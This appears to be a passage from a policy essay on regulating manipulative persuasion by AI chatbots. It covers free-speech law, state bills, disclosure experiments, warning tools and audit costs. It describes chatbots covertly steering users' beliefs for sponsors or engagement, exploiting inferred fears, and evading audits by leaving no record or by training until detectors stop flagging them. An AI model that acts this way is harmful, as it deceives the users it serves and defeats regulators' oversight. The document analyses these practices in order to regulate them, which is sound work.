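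Most of this law is about governments that punish people for their beliefs or force them to reveal or renounce them. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued that the right also protects people against impermissible alteration of their thoughts. The Human Rights Committee has been more specific about elections, writing in 1996 that voters should be able to form opinions independently, free from "manipulative interference of any kind". Such interference could include Case C, and perhaps Case D.

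Neither treaty binds companies directly, so the man in Case C could not take the deployer to the European Court of Human Rights. But states have some duty to protect people from private interference with their rights. A government that knowingly let companies manipulate voters on a large scale might itself be in breach. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect these rights, but the principles are not legally binding.

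An absolute right is also awkward to apply to persuasion. If a manipulative advert violated Article 9's absolute protection of thought, no court could weigh the advertiser's freedom of expression against it, and a charity appeal that used guilt would be a violation that nothing could justify. To avoid this, courts would probably limit the right to something close to brainwashing, and none of the five cases is that extreme. Freedom of thought seems more useful as a reason to legislate than as a claim that a chatbot user could win.

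### The right to receive ideas

Freedom of expression protects listeners as well as speakers. Article 19 of the Covenant and Article 10 of the European Convention both include the freedom to receive information and ideas. The man in Case D therefore has interests on both sides of the question. He doesn't want an assistant to play on his fears, but he benefits from being able to ask it about politics and get an answer that no official has approved.

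European governments may restrict expression by law when necessary for a purpose such as protecting the rights of others, so a narrow rule against covert manipulation would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge there. The AI Act's exemption for lawful persuasion should also help.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution leaves less room for such a law, although it is still unclear how far it covers chatbots. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit against the maker of Character.AI over her son's death. The company mainly argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced, rather than that the company had a right to speak. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the defendants compared Character.AI's characters to the non-player characters in video games, which courts have protected.

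Judge Anne Conway accepted part of this argument. She held that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not yet willing to call the chatbot's output speech, because the defendants had not explained why text assembled by a language model should qualify. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it.

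The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Judge Conway had left the question open, and another court is free to answer it differently.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Opponents of protecting chatbot output as speech say that it has no human speaker. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that a language model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. TLPC added that copyright law already excludes work that no human created, and that protecting chatbot output would keep legislators from addressing the harms it causes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) links this view to researchers who in 2021 described language models as systems that stitch words together without reference to meaning.

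The other side replies that the people involved have rights even if the machine has none. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, including those about training data and guardrails. At a panel organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold observed that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but Americans have a right to read him. He also argued that deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be is an expressive choice. If so, even a rule against excessive flattery would have to satisfy the First Amendment. On the same panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not.

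The digital rights group EFF warns that without legal protection for chatbot output, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument, that a state could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. The risk of governments controlling what chatbots say seems the best reason for some protection, and it does not depend on any theory about what a language model is.

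Dobson Santiago (2026) argues in *The Listener's First Amendment* that courts should ask only whether the output carried meaning for the person who read it. He relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign governments that sent the material had rights too.

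Dobson Santiago also warns that, under this approach, almost any rule about a chatbot would restrict what somebody may read. He would therefore let governments regulate a chatbot's functional design but not its ideas. He admits that this distinction is hardest to draw when a company builds a system to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, because the defect lies in what the system tells the teenager. Case B raises this problem.

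Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between defects and ideas illusory. He thinks strings of words are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. He also cites an Illinois ruling about the game platform Roblox that held that expression does not lose protection for being "impactful". But he is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive messages that the listener was allegedly addicted to and used to harm himself.

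Columbia Journalism Review found in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the matter. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the widow of a man who died has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Personalisation may weaken the First Amendment protection of an AI assistant's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that platforms make protected choices when they curate posts, but AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the Court left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In August 2026 a federal court in California refused to block a state law on personalised feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's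 decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one. On this reasoning, an assistant that selects facts purely to match a user's inferred fears might get less protection than one that follows its developer's editorial policy. But a chatbot, unlike a feed, also writes the words, and most developers set standards for what it may write.

### Would protection cost too much speech?

If chatbot output counts as speech, a US law against using personal data to persuade people would face a difficult precedent. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing without the doctors' consent. Drug companies had used the records to tailor their sales visits. The Court held that a state may not burden speech because the state finds it "too persuasive". It suggested that a broader privacy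 law with only a few narrow exceptions would have been a different case. A general limit on what companies may do with chat histories might therefore survive a challenge that a ban aimed at persuasion would not.

Political falsehoods also get more legal protection in the United States than people may expect. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. But in *Citizens United* (2010), a decision better known for removing limits on corporate political spending, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for the sponsors of election advertising. In Case C, a law exposing the sponsor would therefore have a better chance of surviving in American courts than a law banning the lies.

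Listeners' rights support disclosure too. A reader who has a right to receive ideas and judge them for herself can judge them better if she knows who paid for them. Disclosure may do little to reduce the influence, as the e-book experiment suggests, but it places little burden on speech.

The fourth premise therefore holds for rules against concealed payments in both the EU and the United States. In Case A it also holds for rules that go beyond concealment, because governments have wide powers over commercial speech and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. In Case B, whether it holds depends on the user's age and on whether a court regards the companion's pleas as part of the product's design or as its conversation.

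The premise fails in Case D. A rule against unsponsored answers that are accurate but slanted would require an official standard of balance, and it might lead companies to stop discussing candidates. The rule would prevent some shifts in opinion, but in experiments so far these shifts were mostly modest, owed little to personal data and largely faded within weeks.

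## Rules that would not depend on a purchase

Legislators could protect people's beliefs by regulating the methods companies use to change them, without deciding which beliefs are true. JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, takes this approach in its *Supplementary Report* (2026), whose policy options for chatbots favour rules on design over rules on content.

Few enacted laws go this far. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that the 12 laws mostly cover disclosure that a chatbot is an AI, safeguards for minors, crisis procedures and false claims of professional status. New York has since gone further. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes a law signed on 28 October that restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18, including flattery,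 personal opinions and using what a child confided earlier. The law applies whether or not anyone buys anything, and companies must treat every user as a child until they have established that the user is an adult. Most rules meant for adults are still proposals.

### Limits on the data

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a detailed model law written on behalf of three US advocacy groups. It distinguishes between what a user types and what a company infers or obtains elsewhere. A chatbot could use inferred or outside data only with the user's consent and only if an express request required it. The bill would also ban "emotional profiling", or inferring a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities, beyond what an express request requires.

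This would separate Case D from Case E without anyone having to judge the answers. In Case D, the assistant inferred the man's fear of crime, and he had asked about an election without asking for an answer tailored to his fears. In Case E, the man had apparently told the assistant about his father's stroke and his distrust of drug companies, so it could use both. In Case C, the ban would stop the assistant from using the man's fear, but these clauses would not stop the sponsorship or the lies.

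To enforce the rule, a regulator would compare what the user typed with the text the company's software sent to the model. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, identifies the main way around such checks, which is for a system to infer someone's mood during a conversation, act on it at once and save nothing. The model bill's ban covers this kind of inference, but an investigator might find no trace of it. Kopp argues that the law should therefore apply to a system's ability to infer things about people and treat them differently, whether or not it keeps a record.

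Kopp's preferred federal proposal is the Youth AI Privacy Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in March 2026. It would let chatbots personalise replies to minors only with recently collected data. That limit is easier to check than a ban on inference, but a model could still infer a lot about a minor from the current conversation.

Skladany (2025), in *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes instead keeping research on behavioural economics and neuroscience out of models' training data. This seems unlikely to work, because a model can learn how to frighten or flatter people from novels, speeches and advertisements. Excluding this research would also make models worse at explaining to users how advertisers exploit their biases.

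Any limit on data would somewhat inconvenience users, who would have to repeat themselves or give consent more often. The benefit may also be small, because in the political experiments personal data added only about 5% to a chatbot's effect.

### Limits on the objective

Another approach is to forbid companies from instructing or training a system to shift users' opinions covertly. To enforce this, a regulator would need the system's instructions, any contract with a sponsor, and records of what the developer rewarded in training, but would not need to know what any user believed.

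Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, warned early on about conversational agents built to pursue "targeted influence objectives". In an article for the think tank CEPA, Rosenberg proposed banning AI systems from using people's real-time reactions to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would separate shopping assistants' recommendations from the company's commercial objectives.

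Rosenberg's ban is too wide. If the man in Case E objects that drug companies paid for the trials, and the assistant responds by describing independent ones, the assistant is using his reaction to persuade him, as any good teacher would. A rule against covert objectives would allow this, as well as a service that openly tries to help people stop smoking. It would still prohibit the sponsor's hidden instruction in Case C. It would apply to Case D only if the company had trained the assistant towards some undisclosed goal that produced the one-sided answers.

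A company could avoid the rule by rewarding a model for sales or long conversations, which can lead it to change users' beliefs even if the company never mentions opinions. Legislators could extend the rule to goals that foreseeably have this result, but regulators would then have to test systems as well as read documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that efforts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful.

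*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the influence itself. The cap would compare how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would have developed under a baseline, and limit both each shift and the total. It would work badly for beliefs. The man in Case E gives up his belief about garlic in one large, rapid change, so a cap might block the assistant's help. A slow drift towards one party might stay under the cap. Regulators also lack the neutral baseline it would need.

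### Disclosing sponsors and instructions

Election law already requires some sponsors to identify themselves. A broader rule would also require companies to show users the instructions that steer a chatbot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence on users' views. In their study, 1,500 UK adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards that position on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew. Participants who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, moved only 6.3 points.

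This is a much better result than that of the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment. Perhaps people find it easier to resist when they know what a chatbot is meant to do to them, and not just that somebody paid. But the two studies differ in other ways too, and people may pay less attention to such notices after seeing many of them. The researchers also chose issues on which people had already been persuadable, and tested only one model.

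The rule would also reduce honest campaigns' influence somewhat. Participants who read the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. If a drug company had funded the assistant in Case E, an honest notice might lead the man to reject good advice. He would still have a strong claim to know who paid, because that matters so much to him.

In Case C, disclosure would expose the sponsor and might halve the effect, but it would not remove the lies. Case D has no sponsor and no steering instruction to disclose.

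Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that deployers could misreport their purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and auditable. A regulator would compare the notice with the system's actual instructions and payment records. A company could also train its goal into the model, which would leave no written instruction to show the user. Enforcement abroad would be even harder because, as Mila's *Regulating AI Persuasion* points out, openly available models let anyone in the world run a persuasive campaign cheaply.

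### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes the same standard for conversational AI, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should not design for engagement or revenue at the expense of users' welfare.

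A North Carolina senator introduced a bill in May 2026 that would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot providers. *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026) would bar providers from using data or designing systems to influence users towards results "against the best interests" of those users, and would require providers to be loyal to those interests when personalising content. The bill went to a committee. Another senator tried to add a duty of loyalty to a different bill through *Amendment House Bill 301* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), but the senators set the amendment aside.

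To find under the bill's wording that the assistant in Case C influenced the man against his best interests, a regulator would have to decide whether voting against the candidate was bad for him. The fiduciary principle avoids this problem because the regulator would ask whose interests the company served, and the payment would be the evidence. A lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side has been disloyal even if the client wins, and the deployer in Case C has been disloyal whoever deserves the man's vote.

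Case D probably involves no disloyalty, because nobody's interests competed with the man's. A regulator might find disloyalty if internal documents showed that the company had chosen selective answers to keep people talking. The duty suits Case E best. It would allow the assistant to use what it knows about his family, and might even oblige it to speak up about the tablets.

The main drawback is that the bill gives developers little idea of what to change. It defines best interests as those affected when a user entrusts a company with "data, labor, or attention". ITIF (2025) cited a duty of loyalty in an earlier North Carolina bill as an example of a sweeping and restrictive measure. The newer bill would also have companies set out the duties in their terms of service, where their lawyers could define them narrowly.

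### Tools that warn the user

A tool on the user's side can check a chatbot's replies and warn about manipulation, without restricting the chatbot itself. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. For about half of them, an interface tagged manipulative replies and let users see the wording, the tactic and the incentive behind it. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the other participants' beliefs did.

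But the tool had access to the tactic the chatbot chose before writing each reply, which an independent tool would lack. When the team tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier's labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence for disclosing a chatbot's planned tactics than for detecting them from its text.

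*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) did detect manipulation from text. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to flatter them and favour certain brands, among other things. A cartoon dog barked when a classifier detected manipulation. With these immediate warnings, people followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% without any warning. Three other versions, which briefed people beforehand or made them write a response, had no significant effect. However, the manipulation was fairly blatant. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly in several sentences and its rival in a single plain one.

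In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. Nearly all became more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. The extension works without the chatbot company's cooperation, but it sends conversations to an outside model, which creates another privacy risk.

A law could require chatbot companies to let users connect such tools. A regulator would only need to check that the connection worked. Winters and colleagues propose letting users download their chat logs, which would help with checking old conversations but would not provide warnings during a new one. A company could evade detection by training its model until the popular tools stopped flagging its responses.

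These tools have an advantage in Case D, because a voter can choose one that has a view on balance, much as he chooses a newspaper. In Case C, a tool might catch the false claims but could not detect the sponsor. In Case E, it might wrongly flag the mention of the father's stroke as an appeal to fear, and the man might stop listening.

### Outside audits

Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that current AI laws rely too much on companies testing themselves. Companies choose the method and even define the harm. The EU's code of practice on harmful manipulation also leaves much of the testing to developers. Researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows people, but chats are private, so outsiders need users to donate them or a legal right of access. Belli's model is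 EU food law, which defines what is safe and has authorities take samples.

North Carolina's bill would apply something like this to chatbots that deal substantially with health. Their operators would need an annual third-party audit, and officials could examine the code and models and test the chatbots' responses. Salvi and colleagues also suggest independent audits of hidden instructions.

Outsiders can find some kinds of bias without this access. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), for example, reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators. In Case D, an auditor could run the profile test suggested earlier for ChatGPT. Finding the sponsor in Case C would probably require internal records.

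Giving regulators access to chat logs would seriously threaten privacy, since the logs record what citizens think about politics, religion and their own health. Winters and colleagues would require governments to get a wiretap warrant before compelling access to them. Regulators could oversee companies and still protect privacy if they could freely inspect the systems' instructions and training records but read conversations only from volunteers. Companies might still recognise the volunteers' accounts and treat them better than others, so auditors should recruit people with ordinary accounts and keep their names from the company.

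### A worked audit

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether personal data makes an assistant more persuasive about a proposed law. It recruits volunteers who already use the assistant and randomly assigns half to talk to it with its usual access to their data, and half to talk to the same model without that access. Everyone rates their support for the law from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

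The effect of the data is the difference between the two groups' average changes. If support rises by 6 points in the group with data and 5 points in the group without, the data added 1 point.

People's opinions move by very different amounts, so a small audit could easily mistake chance for an effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then:

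2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the changes vary between people. If it is 25 points, detecting a one-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 1 = 9,800 people in each group. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic, since Smith and colleagues assumed about 22 when planning their experiment and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results imply about 27.

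Smith and colleagues paid participants $14 an hour for a 30-minute session, or $7 each. At that rate, the payments would be:

| Difference to detect | People in each group | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,090 | about $15,000 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | about $137,000 |
| 0.43 points, the average effect of personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | about 53,000 | about $742,000 |

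The payments exclude staff, recruitment and technical work, and they cover only one question put to one version of one assistant. Auditing four assistants on ten topics would cost about $5.5 million at the one-point standard and about $610,000 at the three-point standard. Even if personal data had no effect, about two of those 40 audits would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

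A regulator with a modest budget could afford to run audits on many topics if each were sized to detect a three-point effect, but such an audit would detect a one-point effect only about 15% of the time. The regulator would probably do better to choose a few important topics, such as a national election, and repeat any audit that found an effect. The law could also make companies pay for the audits, as North Carolina's bill would for health chatbots.

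Even a large audit would miss some kinds of influence. In Case C, the sponsor's instruction and the lies would affect both groups, so the comparison would show only what the man's data added. To measure the effect of the instruction and the lies, the auditor would have to compare the assistant with and without the instruction. In Case D, the data might push people who fear crime away from a candidate and push others towards her, leaving an average difference close to zero. The auditor could analyse the people who fear crime separately, but if they were a quarter of the volunteers, the audit would need four times as many volunteers.

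A positive result would not prove manipulation either. An audit of beliefs about garlic and blood pressure might find a large effect because the assistant in Case E used personal data to choose relevant evidence. A large effect is a good reason to examine the instructions and read the volunteers' conversations, but it is not enough to justify a fine.

An auditor also cannot use one conversation to detect a change that takes months. The auditor could follow both groups for a year, but people would drop out, and those whose assistant had no memory might leave sooner because it was less useful. The groups would then stop being comparable. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income found little effect, but it tested an assistant that argued about a policy, not a companion that someone confides in every evening.
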